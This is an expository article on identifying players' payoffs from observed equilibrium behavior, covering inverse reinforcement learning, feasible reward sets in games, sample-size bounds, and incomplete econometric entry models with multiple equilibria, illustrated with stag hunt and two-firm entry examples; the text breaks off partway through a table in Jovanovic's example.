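# Multiple equilibria and the identification of payoffs from strategic behavior

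## Inferring payoffs from behavior, and what other players add to the problem

Inferring payoffs from behavior means using what people, firms or machines do to work out their goals. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the one who acts. Economists have studied this problem at least since the 1940s, when Paul Samuelson, in his work on revealed preference, asked whether a shopper's purchases at different prices were consistent with pursuing any stable goal. Machine learning researchers call payoffs rewards or utilities, and call inferring rewards from behavior inverse reinforcement learning.

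Researchers infer payoffs mainly to predict behavior under conditions that nobody has yet observed. Someone who knows only that an airline flies a certain route can forecast that it will keep flying it, but someone who also knows what the airline earns there can work out how it would respond to a new rise in landing fees. But many different payoffs fit the same behavior, even for a person who acts alone. When several agents respond to one another, the same payoffs can also support several stable patterns of behavior, and the researcher sees only the pattern that happened to arise.

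### One person choosing alone

Suppose Ann always chooses tea over coffee or water, and coffee over water. Her choices rank the drinks, but they don't show whether she likes tea a little or a lot more than coffee. Payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 for tea, coffee and water fit her choices, and so do 102, 101 and 100, or 50, 1 and 0. Payoffs of zero for all three also fit, if we allow that an indifferent person may happen to make the same choices every time.

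Choices that involve chance narrow this down. If Ann also chooses between coffee for certain and a coin flip between tea and water, a researcher can learn more about where her payoff from coffee lies between the other two. Enough choices of this kind determine her payoffs except for the zero point and the unit of measurement, because adding a constant to all her payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, would not change her choices.

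Mistakes also help identify payoffs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied a chooser who errs more often when two options are close in value. In the usual formula, the probability of taking tea over coffee is e^(βr) / (1 + e^(βr)), where r is the payoff of tea minus that of coffee and β measures how rarely the chooser errs. If β is 1 and Ann takes tea 73% of the time, r is about 1. If she never erred, her choices would show that she prefers tea but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the precise form of the errors. Many other kinds of noise do not reveal the size of the difference.

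Sequential decisions add a further ambiguity. Suppose each step from a state s to a next state s′ earns a reward, and a person maximizes the sum of rewards, with each later step discounted by a factor γ below 1. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step leaves the best path unchanged, although the rewards of single steps may look quite different. Along a path that starts at s₀, the discounted additions are −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁), then −γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every path from that start. Andrew Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that this change, called potential shaping, preserves optimal behavior in every environment. A year later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Stuart Russell described the set of all rewards that make a given behavior optimal, and noted that having many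 such rewards was a key issue for every method they proposed. More data do not remove the ambiguity, since *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, starts from the observation that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not determine the reward.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues call it unproblematic when every reward that fits leads to the same result in the intended use, and most of it is unproblematic for someone who only wants good behavior in the same environment. But they show that if rewards may depend on the next state, a reward learned in one environment can be essentially unconstrained wherever a second environment works differently. This bears directly on games because the other players are part of any one player's environment, and they can change what they do.

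### Games, best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The stag hunt is a standard small example. Two hunters each go after a stag or a hare. A stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. With the payoffs that appear in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018), and the first hunter's payoff written first, the game is:

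| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against what the others are doing. In the stag hunt, a hunter's best response is to match the partner, since stag gives 2 rather than 1 when the partner hunts stag, and hare gives 1 rather than 0 when the partner hunts hare. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The stag hunt has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomization: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but hunting hare is safer because it gives 1 whatever the partner does, while hunting stag may give nothing. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter hunts stag half the time and expects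 1 from either action.

### What identification asks

A researcher may fail to learn payoffs because the sample is too small or because even an unlimited sample of that kind would not reveal them. Identification concerns the second problem. To study it, we suppose the researcher knows the exact probability of every outcome and ask which payoffs are consistent with those probabilities. If only one value is, the payoffs are point identified. Otherwise, the consistent values form an identified set, which may still be informative about the question at hand, as de Paula (2012) points out in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*. Researchers may also aim for less than exact payoffs. The goal in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for example, is a reward that approximately preserves the players' strategic behavior.

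Games make the question harder in three ways. The first concerns payoffs at combinations of actions that nobody plays. Suppose the two hunters always hunt stag. If this is an equilibrium, each hunter's payoff from stag next to a stag hunter is at least the payoff from hare next to a stag hunter. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through this case and find that this inequality is the only constraint on each player's payoffs. A hunter's two payoffs next to a hare hunter are unconstrained, because the partner never hunts hare. Ann's choices, by contrast, rank the drinks she turned down below the one she took. The payoffs that fit a given equilibrium make up its feasible payoff set, which is always large. It even contains the game in which every payoff is zero, as Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Rates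 for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*.

When players randomize, more combinations of actions occur, but behavior still may not identify payoffs. Suppose the partner hunts stag half the time. Hunting stag is worth 1 on average if it pays 2 next to a stag hunter and 0 next to a hare hunter. It is also worth 1 on average if it pays 1 next to either, so that the partner's choice doesn't matter. The hunter behaves the same way in both cases. Liu and Lin (2026) make this averaging central to *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, arguing that a researcher who sees responses to only a few patterns of rival behavior cannot tell a payoff that depends on the rival from one that does not.

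The same payoffs can have several equilibria, which creates a separate difficulty. Two villages of hunters may have exactly the payoffs in the table, yet one hunts stag and the other hare. A researcher who attributed the difference to taste would mistake a convention, a regularity that people follow because others do, for a preference. Multiple equilibria also complicate statistical estimation, which usually looks for the payoffs that make the observed data most probable. If a model allows several outcomes without specifying their relative likelihood, that probability cannot be computed, as Borkovsky, Ellickson and colleagues (2014) explain in *Multiplicity of Equilibria and Information Structures in Empirical Games*. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model incomplete.

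The equilibrium selection rule determines which equilibrium the players end up in, and the researcher usually does not know it. Koh (2022), in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information*, defines the rule as an assignment of probabilities to outcomes in each situation. The only restriction is that outcomes that are not equilibria get zero probability. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification (2020)*, a survey, distinguishes this problem from the older ones of missing or imprecise data because economic theory often provides no information about the selection rule. The game theorist Roger Myerson, whom de Paula quotes, thought that selection depended on the psychology of perception and the players' cultural background.

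Payoffs can also influence equilibrium selection, including payoffs that no one receives once play has settled. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021), two programs learned to play a stag hunt by trial and error. They rarely settled on hunting stag, and the worse the payoff for hunting stag alone, the less often they did. Neither pure equilibrium produces that payoff, so a researcher who observed only the settled play would not see a payoff that had helped determine the outcome.

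### A two-firm entry game

The standard model in the econometric literature is a game of market entry. De Paula traces it to Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss, who in 1991 modeled small firms deciding whether to open in a local market, and to an earlier study by Paul Bjorn and Quang Vuong, in which a husband and wife each decide whether to take a job. A version with fixed numbers illustrates most of what follows.

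Two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns 0. Firm i earns uᵢ if it enters alone and uᵢ − dᵢ if the other firm enters too. Competition therefore costs firm i dᵢ, and the interaction effect, the change in a firm's gain from entering when its rival enters, is −dᵢ. For each market, new values of u₁ and u₂ are drawn independently from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. Both firms see both values before they decide. The researcher sees who entered in a very large number of markets, but never sees u₁ or u₂. The true values of d₁ and d₂ are both 0.5.

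A firm whose rival stays out enters when its u is above 0. A firm whose rival enters does so only when its u is above 0.5. (Ties have probability zero.) Each u therefore falls into one of three bands, and the pair of bands settles which outcomes are equilibria in pure strategies:

| | u₂ below 0 | u₂ from 0 to 0.5 | u₂ above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ below 0 | no entrant (25%) | firm 2 alone (12.5%) | firm 2 alone (12.5%) |
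| u₁ from 0 to 0.5 | firm 1 alone (12.5%) | firm 1 alone or firm 2 alone (6.25%) | firm 2 alone (6.25%) |
| u₁ above 0.5 | firm 1 alone (12.5%) | firm 1 alone (6.25%) | both enter (6.25%) |

The percentages are the probabilities that the draws land in each cell. The middle cell is the region with multiple equilibria. Take u₁ = 0.3 and u₂ = 0.4. If firm 1 is in, it earns 0.3 and stays in, while firm 2 would earn −0.1 by entering and stays out. If firm 2 is in, firm 1 would earn −0.2 by entering and stays out. The market has room for only one firm, and the payoffs don't determine which one enters. Firm 1 can be the entrant even though firm 2 would earn more, because an equilibrium requires only that neither firm gain by changing its own decision. The middle cell also has an equilibrium in which both firms randomize, which the example omits, as does much of the literature.

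Now let each firm be the entrant in half of the markets in the middle cell. Firm 1 is then alone in 12.5 + 12.5 + 6.25 = 31.25% of markets as the only equilibrium, and in a further 3.125% by selection. The researcher's data, with sampling error gone, are these:

| Outcome | Share of markets |
|---|---|
| No entrant | 25% |
| Firm 1 alone | 34.375% |
| Firm 2 alone | 34.375% |
| Both enter | 6.25% |

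A different selection rule would have produced different data from the same payoffs. If firm 1 always got the contested markets, it would be alone in 37.5% of all markets and firm 2 in 31.25%. Different payoffs can also produce the same data if the selection rule differs too. If competition cost firm 1 only 0.4 and firm 2 about 0.583, and firm 1 got about 11% of the contested markets, the four shares would be exactly as in the table. A researcher who knows how the u's are distributed, but not the costs of competition or the selection rule, cannot tell this case from the true one.

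### What the firms know and the researcher does not

The values u₁ and u₂ are shocks, the parts of the payoffs that the researcher does not observe. Applied models usually split payoffs into a part that depends on covariates (observed variables such as the size of a town) and a shock that stands for everything else. Shocks can be common to all players or specific to one. In Koh's fast-food example, a town's general taste for burgers raises the profits of both McDonald's and Burger King, while loyalty to one brand raises only that brand's profits. The entry example has no covariates and no common shock. This keeps the arithmetic short, but it makes payoffs harder to infer than in many real applications, where variation in covariates provides extra evidence.

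A game has complete information when the players see all the shocks, as the two firms do here. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each firm correctly anticipates the other's decision, so neither would want to reverse its own afterward. The assumption of complete information suits rivals who have watched each other for years better than it suits strangers.

Under incomplete information, each firm sees only its own shock and has to guess whether its rival will enter. If firm 2 enters with probability p, firm 1 expects to earn u₁ − 0.5p and enters when u₁ is above 0.5p. The same holds for firm 2, so p = (1 − 0.5p)/2, which gives p = 0.4 and an entry threshold of 0.2 for both. This equilibrium is unique. No firm enters in 36% of markets, each is alone in 24%, and both enter in 16%. When both enter, both can lose money. For example, two firms with u = 0.3 each lose 0.2. The payoffs and the distribution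 of the shocks are the same as in the original example, and only the firms' information differs.

A researcher who guesses wrong about what firms know will therefore misread the data. If shocks are private and independent, the firms' entry decisions are independent whatever the values of d₁ and d₂. In the data above, each firm enters 40.625% of the time, so if their decisions were independent, both would enter about 16.5% of markets, but the true share is 6.25%. A researcher who assumed private information would have to explain the shortfall by a link between the shocks that does not exist. According to Borkovsky and colleagues, Paul Grieco showed in 2013 that the choice between assuming public and private information can change the conclusions drawn from the same data. He proposed a model in which part of each shock is public and part private, but under that model the data may only bound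 the payoffs.

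## What one observed equilibrium reveals about payoffs

A single observed equilibrium leaves most payoffs unidentified, even when the researcher knows the players' strategies exactly, the payoffs contain no shocks, and the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

### Counting the constraints

Take a player with n actions who faces one opponent with n actions. Let aᵢⱼ be the player's payoff from action i when the opponent plays j, and let yⱼ be the probability that the opponent plays j. On average, action i earns

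mᵢ = y₁aᵢ₁ + y₂aᵢ₂ + … + yₙaᵢₙ.

In equilibrium, every action a player uses earns the same average payoff, and no unused action earns more, because otherwise the player could gain by switching. The feasible payoff set contains all payoffs that satisfy these conditions for both players.

In the stag hunt, the conditions depend on two differences. Let s be a hunter's gain from hunting stag rather than hare when the partner hunts stag, and let h be the same gain when the partner hunts hare. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, s is 1 and h is −1. If both hunters always hunt stag, the researcher learns only the inequality found earlier, s ≥ 0, for each hunter. If both hunt stag half the time, the researcher learns that s/2 + h/2 = 0, so h = −s.

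The equality does not determine the sign of s. It also holds when s = −1 and h = 1, in which case each hunter wants to do the opposite of the other. Hunting stag half the time is an equilibrium of that game too, so a researcher who sees both hunters do this cannot tell whether they want to match or to differ.

The entry example works the same way. In a market where u₁ = 0.3, u₂ = 0.4 and competition lowers each firm's payoff by 0.5, suppose the researcher knows that staying out pays 0. If firm 1 always enters and firm 2 always stays out, the researcher learns that u₁ ≥ 0 and u₂ ≤ d₂. The researcher learns nothing about d₁, not even its sign, because firm 1 never faces a competitor.

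This market also has a mixed equilibrium, in which firm 1 enters with probability 0.8 and firm 2 with probability 0.6. Firm 1 then expects 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0 from entering, the same as from staying out. The researcher learns that u₁ = 0.6d₁ and u₂ = 0.8d₂, but not the size or sign of these numbers. Firm 1's entry rate of 80% is informative only about firm 2's payoffs, because it is the rate at which firm 2 breaks even. Firm 1's behavior reveals nothing about its own payoffs except that it is willing to take either action.

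In a two-player game with n actions each, a player has n² payoffs, and an equilibrium places only n − 1 conditions on them. If the player uses k actions, k − 1 of the conditions are equalities and n − k are inequalities. In a pure equilibrium, the conditions involve only the n payoffs against the action the opponent takes. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs against one opposing action changes no best response, so only n(n − 1) payoff differences matter. With ten actions, the researcher has nine conditions on 90 differences.

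### Different games behind the same play

Zero payoffs fit any observed equilibrium, because no player can gain by switching when every outcome is worth the same. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) counts zero payoffs among the spurious solutions. Payoffs that depend only on the opponent's action also fit, because a player still gains nothing by switching. Observing more equilibria would not rule out zero payoffs, because each equilibrium condition only compares a player's payoffs with one another.

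A researcher could discard such payoffs as uninteresting, but others that fit are harder to dismiss. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already noted in 2021 that learning from a single equilibrium has inherent limits. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the problem with two alternatives to the stag hunt, here called games A and B. Both fit hunters who always hunt stag:

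| Hunter 1, hunter 2 | Stag hunt | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| stag, stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| stag, hare | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| hare, stag | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Pure equilibria | both stag; both hare | both stag | both stag; one stag and one hare |

In game A, hunting stag is better whatever the partner does, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare disappears. A researcher who relied on game A would predict that no village hunts hare. Game B has equilibria in which one hunter goes after a stag alone. In the true stag hunt, that hunter gets nothing and would do better to switch to hare.

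The extra equilibria of game B depend on a tie, because hunting hare and hunting stag both yield 2 when the other player hunts stag. In any two-by-two game where hunting stag together is an equilibrium, one hunter can hunt stag alone in equilibrium only if the other is indifferent between hare and stag. Larger games can have extra equilibria without ties. If each hunter had a third option, such as fishing, the researcher would know nothing about payoffs when one hunts hare and the other fishes. That combination could be a strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by switching.

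Freihaut and Ramponi contrast this with the single-agent case, where all optimal strategies have the same value. Equilibria of a game can differ in value, as the two pure equilibria of the stag hunt do. Constant payoffs are useless for predicting a single agent's behavior too, but payoffs that make the agent's observed choice strictly best also predict that choice. In a game, payoffs can make the observed equilibrium strict and still allow a different one.

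They therefore judge a prediction by its Nash gap, the most that any player could gain by deviating alone under the true payoffs. Suppose two programs train on game B, and one ends up hunting stag while the other hunts hare. In the true stag hunt, either would gain 1 by switching alone, so the Nash gap is 1. If both programs had settled on hare, the gap would be 0, even though both would earn less than if they both hunted stag.

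### Games played over changing states

In a Markov game, the players act repeatedly while a state, such as the number of animals left, changes between rounds. Their actions influence which state comes next. For a pure equilibrium, Freihaut and Ramponi give an explicit formula for the rewards that fit. A reward function for one player fits if, for some function V of the state and some function L that is never negative,

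R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − L(s, a).

Here a is the combination of all players' actions, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows state s, and γ is the discount factor. L is zero when everyone plays the equilibrium actions and can be positive when only this player deviates.

V(s) is what the player expects to earn from state s onward in equilibrium, and L(s, a) is the loss from deviating once to action a. The deviation therefore earns V(s) − L(s, a) in total. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state gives the formula for the current step's reward. With a single state and γ = 0, setting V = 2 and L = 1 gives the stag hunt's payoffs when the other player hunts stag, which are 2 for stag and 1 for hare.

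A player's reward can take any value when another player deviates, because the equilibrium conditions cover only one deviation at a time. The formula in the February 2025 version of the paper also sets L to zero in these cases, which would determine the rewards there, but neither the definition of equilibrium nor the paper's own stag hunt supports that restriction. The free choice of V is the same potential shaping as in the single-agent case, with Φ = −V, except that each player in a game has a separate V.

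In the version of their paper presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that choosing arbitrarily from the feasible set of rewards can lead to a large Nash gap. They construct a Markov game where the gap is of order 1/(1 − γ) if a method picks any non-constant reward from that set and a learning program then finds an equilibrium for it. This is about as large as the gap can be, because discounted rewards can add up to no more than the largest reward times 1/(1 − γ). The first joint choice in their game sends the players permanently to one of three states, so a mismatch at the start affects every later round. This worst case does not show how often inferred rewards fail so badly.

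Freihaut and Ramponi propose to remedy this by accepting only rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game remains an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the equilibrium in which both hunt hare adds the condition h ≤ 0, which excludes games A and B. The mixed equilibrium adds h = −s. Together, the three equilibria determine s and h up to the unit of measurement, apart from the case where both are zero. But the researcher would have to know equilibria that nobody played, and Freihaut and Ramponi acknowledge that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general. They turn instead to quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always.

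### How many observations the feasible set requires

In practice, a researcher sees a sample of actions and has to estimate the strategies from it. Barbara and colleagues ask how many observations are necessary to estimate the feasible payoff set of a two-player game with an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume payoffs between −1 and 1 and measure the error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets. This is the farthest that any payoff table in one set lies from the nearest table in the other, where the distance between two tables is the largest difference in any single entry.

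For exact equilibria, no finite number of observations is always enough to estimate the set of payoffs that fit a player's behavior. Suppose Bea and Carl both have partners who always hunt stag. Bea never hunts hare, so stag must give her at least as high a payoff as hare (s ≥ 0). Carl hunts hare one day in a million. Because he uses both actions, they must give him equal payoffs (s = 0). Payoffs of 1 for stag and −1 for hare fit Bea, but the nearest payoffs that fit Carl are 0 and 0. The sets of payoffs that fit the two hunters are therefore at least 1 apart, although a thousand days of observation would reveal a difference in their behavior with a probability of only about 0.1%.

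Barbara and colleagues prove that if Carl hunts hare with probability π, a researcher watching Bea needs, on average, at least log(1/(4δ)) / log(1/(1 − π)) observations to keep the probability of confusing the two at or below δ. For δ = 5%, this is about 160 observations when π is 1%, and about 16,000 when π is 0.01%. Since π could be arbitrarily small, the researcher could never safely stop, even if an error probability of almost 1 were acceptable.

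This impossibility comes from taking exact equilibrium literally. If Carl once shot a hare by accident, the theory would still require him to be indifferent between hare and stag. One way to avoid the problem is to assume that players use an action either never or with at least some probability π_min. Barbara and colleagues show that the number of observations necessary in the worst case is then of order

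log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The term before the plus sign is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players use, and the term after it is the number needed to estimate how often they use them. Halving ε quadruples the second term. A simple method that computes the observed frequencies and returns all payoffs for which they are an equilibrium achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. The number of observations grows with n rather than n² because the feasible set depends on the payoffs only through the players' strategies, and each strategy consists of n probabilities.

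In a Markov game, the researcher must also estimate how actions change the state. Freihaut and Ramponi derive how many observations are enough when the equilibrium is pure, and this number grows with the number of possible combinations of the players' actions. With ten actions each, two players have 100 combinations and five players have 100,000.

Approximate equilibrium removes the sudden jump between Bea's and Carl's payoffs. Suppose players may pass up gains of at most α. Carl's occasional hares cost him πs on average, so his payoffs fit the observed play if s ≤ α/π. If α is 0.01 and π is one in a million, s can be as high as 10,000, so the condition rules out nothing when s cannot exceed 2. However, Barbara and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound on the number of observations of order (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α), so the same precision takes a hundred times as many observations at α =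 0.01 as at α = 1. The hard cases involve actions played with probability close to α, where a slight change in frequency noticeably changes which payoffs fit. The same simple method achieves this rate when ε is small.

A larger α requires fewer observations but allows more payoffs, and at α = 2 every payoff fits. The researcher has to choose α in advance.

More observations reduce the error in estimating the feasible set, but they do not make the set itself smaller. A researcher who accepts π_min and watches Bea and her partner hunt stag for a billion days would know almost exactly which payoffs fit, but these would still include zero payoffs, game A and game B.

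### Play against different opponents

A researcher can learn more about a player's payoffs by observing how it responds to other strategies by its rival. Suppose firm 1, with u₁ = 0.3 and d₁ = 0.5, knows the probability q with which its rival enters. It expects to earn 0.3 − 0.5q from entering, so it enters when q is below 0.6. If the researcher sees it enter at q = 0.5 and stay out at q = 0.7, then u₁ is at least 0.5d₁ and at most 0.7d₁. Both bounds can hold only if d₁ is not negative, so firm 1 cannot gain from competition. Observations at more values of q would narrow the range for u₁/d₁ toward 0.6 but, as with Ann, would never identify the scale of the payoffs. These inferences hold even if the rival is not playing a best response.

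If firm 1 errs according to the formula used for Ann, with β equal to 1, the researcher can also recover the scale of its payoffs. Firm 1 enters 57.4% of the time against a rival that always stays out, and 45.0% of the time against one that always enters. These frequencies imply profits of 0.3 and −0.2, so d₁ is 0.5. Against a rival with q = 0.6, firm 1 enters exactly half the time. A researcher who saw only this could not distinguish it from a firm that is indifferent between entering and staying out whatever its rival does.

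More generally, each opposing strategy gives n − 1 equations for a player who has n actions and errs in this way. When both players have ten actions, ten sufficiently different opposing strategies determine all 90 payoff differences, provided the researcher knows the player's precision, meaning how rarely the player errs. If the precision is unknown, the differences are again determined only up to scale.

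In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Antoine Bergerault and co-authors study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds with errors of this kind. Their main example is a ranger service planning patrols against poachers. They prove that in some games, if the researcher only sees the follower respond to one fixed leader strategy, no method can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss from misjudging the follower falls below a certain fixed amount. This holds however many responses the researcher observes. The leader can do better by varying its strategy. Their algorithm starts with a range of strategies and then repeatedly picks the one whose response should be most informative, given the responses so far. The leader's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K responses, and no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.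 The guarantee requires a starting phase that can be very long, because its length grows exponentially with the follower's precision and the size of the payoffs.

In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm matched or outperformed every alternative tested. The second-best method learned only from poachers' responses to a single equilibrium patrol, so one strategy can be informative enough in practice, although the impossibility result shows that it is not in the worst case. A ranger service can also choose its patrols, whereas an economist studying airlines has to rely on whatever variation in rivals' behavior occurred, and the airlines' own payoffs may have changed at the same time.

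## Models that predict several outcomes, or none

Economists usually estimate games by using a model to work out what the firms would do at each possible value of the payoffs, then keeping the values whose predictions match the data. This requires the model to predict an outcome. In the entry example, the model doesn't predict who enters in 6.25% of markets, because either firm could be the only entrant. In other games, some shocks leave no stable combination of actions.

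### Incomplete and incoherent models

*Simultaneous equations models for discrete outcomes* (Chesher and Rosen, 2012) defines incompleteness and incoherence using the set of outcomes that a model allows for given payoffs, covariates and shocks. Payoff values are incomplete if, with positive probability over the covariates and shocks, this set contains more than one outcome, and incoherent if, with positive probability, it is empty. A tie that happens with probability zero counts as neither. A model usually admits many payoff values. It is incomplete if at least one of them is incomplete and incoherent if at least one is incoherent, so the same model can be both.

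In a game with two players and two actions, the signs of the interaction effects determine which problem arises. In the entry example both effects are negative, and when u₁ and u₂ both lie between 0 and 0.5, either firm could be the one that enters. Both effects would be positive for two restaurants that draw diners to the same street, so that each earns 0.5 more if the other opens. When u₁ and u₂ both lie between −0.5 and 0, each restaurant would open if the other did but not alone, so it is an equilibrium for both to open and also for neither to open.

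When the firms' effects on each other have opposite signs, a market may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose firm 1 is a discount shop that gains 0.5 from the customers a department store attracts, and firm 2 is the department store, which loses 0.5 to the discount shop. Alone in the market, they would earn u₁ = −0.2 and u₂ = 0.3. If neither is in the market, the department store enters to earn 0.3. The discount shop then enters, because it would earn −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. The department store now earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and leaves. Without it the discount shop earns −0.2 and leaves too, so the market is empty again. No pure-strategy equilibrium exists whenever u₁ is between −0.5 and 0 and u₂ is between 0 and 0.5, which is also 6.25% of markets.

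This market has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which the discount shop enters with probability 0.6 and the department store with probability 0.4. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomize, so the incoherence comes from considering only pure strategies.

Effects can also have opposite signs within a single firm. *Simultaneously incomplete and incoherent (SII) dynamic LDV models* (Hajivassiliou, 2023) estimates that being short of finance makes a firm substantially less likely to innovate, while innovating more than doubles the probability that it runs short. For some shocks, the model then predicts no outcome, because the firm would innovate if and only if it had enough money, and would have enough money if and only if it did not innovate.

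With more than two players, the same payoffs can make a model both incomplete and incoherent, giving several equilibria for some shocks and none for others. A simple example has four firms in two pairs that do not interact. One pair is two competing firms, and the other is a discount shop and a department store.

### Why no likelihood exists

The likelihood of given payoffs is the probability of the data if those payoffs are true. Researchers cannot compute it in an incomplete model, as the entry example shows. With d₁ = d₂ = 0.5, firm 1 alone is an equilibrium in 37.5% of markets, and so is firm 2 alone. No entry is an equilibrium in 25%, and entry by both is one in 6.25%. These shares sum to 106.25% because the contested markets count twice. In the two-shop example, the corresponding sum is 93.75%.

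A researcher who treated these numbers as probabilities would overestimate d. With the observed shares, and assuming that the two firms are alike, the most "probable" d is about 0.69 rather than 0.5, because a larger d enlarges the region that is counted twice.

A selection rule would correct the calculation by dividing the contested markets between the firms, so that each market counts once. Cooper (2002) writes the likelihood this way in *Estimation and Identification of Structural Parameters in the Presence of Multiple Equilibria*. It is an average over the equilibria, weighted by how often each occurs, but these weights are also unknown.

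### Requiring a single outcome

Early researchers avoided the difficulty by restricting the payoffs. Heckman's *Dummy Endogenous Variables in a Simultaneous Equation System* (1978) studied systems of equations in which discrete outcomes can depend on one another. For two yes-or-no choices, his main condition holds if one of the two interaction effects is zero. If firm 1 has no effect on firm 2, firm 2 decides based on its own shock, firm 1 responds, and there is always exactly one outcome. If neither effect is zero and the shocks can take any value, there is always a region of shock values with two equilibria or with none.

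Econometricians came to call this requirement coherency. The 1979 paper *Coherency Conditions in Simultaneous Linear Equation Models with Endogenous Switching Regimes* uses the word to mean that a model has a unique solution, so a model with no solution or two solutions would fail. Lewbel (1997), in *Coherence and Completeness of Structural Models Containing a Dummy Endogenous Variable*, calls a model complete and coherent if every value of the covariates, parameters and errors leads to exactly one outcome. Many estimators require this property.

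In games, as Pua (2019) points out in *Simultaneous equations for discrete outcomes*, imposing coherency conditions effectively turns a model of joint decisions into a recursive one, in which one player's decision can affect the other's but not the reverse. That may suit a public post office that opens regardless of what the shop next door does. For two competing airlines, it leaves out one of the two effects the researcher wants to study.

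In the entry example, suppose a researcher assumes that competition does not affect firm 2, so that d₂ = 0, and allows each firm's average u to differ from zero. The three remaining parameters can then match the data exactly. Firm 2 enters 40.625% of markets, which fits an average u₂ of about −0.19. Firm 1 enters 57.9% of the markets that firm 2 stays out of and 15.4% of those that it enters, which fits an average u₁ of about 0.16 and a d₁ of about 0.85. The researcher would conclude that firm 2 is the weaker firm and is unaffected by competition, while firm 1 is strongly affected by it. Assuming d₁ = 0 instead would reverse these conclusions. The firms are in fact identical, and the researcher could not detect the mistake with any amount of data from these markets.

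A researcher can instead keep both effects and make an assumption about the problematic shocks. Chesher and Rosen compare several such assumptions. One is that markets without an equilibrium never appear in the data. In the example with the two shops, excluding these markets raises the share of markets with both shops from 18.75% to 20%. Another is that any outcome can occur in these markets, so the share with both shops could be anything from 18.75% to 25%. If the shops play the mixed equilibrium in these markets, the share is about 20.3%, which only the second assumption allows.

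Some researchers also discard the markets with several equilibria from the model so that they can use an ordinary likelihood again. But the data usually still include those markets. In the entry example, discarding them would raise the predicted share of markets without an entrant above 25% for any positive d₁ and d₂, but the observed share is exactly 25%.

### Leaving the outcome open

In a 2003 paper, Tamer treated incoherence and incompleteness as separate problems and asked what could be learned from a model with several equilibria without such simplifying assumptions. On this view, a model can be incomplete without being defective, since it contains what the theory implies about behavior and leaves the rest open. Tamer extended this treatment to shocks for which no pure equilibrium exists by allowing any outcome in those cases. De Paula notes that this makes sense if the players randomize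 or choose in some way the theory does not cover.

Each payoff value then corresponds to a set of possible outcome distributions rather than to one. In the entry example, the true payoffs allow firm 1 to be alone in anywhere from 31.25% to 37.5% of markets. *Indirect Inference in Incomplete and Partially Identified Econometric Models* (Li and Henry, 2026) defines payoffs as fitting the data if the true distribution belongs to the set corresponding to those payoffs. It describes the loss of point identification as the drawback of taking incompleteness seriously. The size of that loss depends on the game.

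### Jovanovic's example

*Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (Jovanovic, 1989) presents a small game in which two firms decide whether to enter. A firm that stays out earns 0. If firm i enters alone, it earns uᵢ, which is uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, so entering alone is never profitable. If both firms enter, each earns uᵢ + Δ, where Δ is at least 0 and below 1. The shocks u₁ and u₂ are independent, and both firms observe both of them.

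Neither firm entering is always an equilibrium. Both entering is an equilibrium as well if both shocks are at least −Δ, which has probability Δ × Δ = Δ². One firm entering alone is never an equilibrium. If the firms enter with probability λ whenever entry by both is possible, the probability of seeing both in the market is

P(1,1) = λΔ².

This is the only informative number in the data, since the remaining markets have no entrants. Suppose both firms enter a quarter of the markets. As λ cannot exceed 1, Δ² must be at least 0.25, so Δ is at least 0.5. Every value from 0.5 up to 1 fits:

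| Interaction effect Δ | Markets where both could enter | How often they then do so |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 31% |

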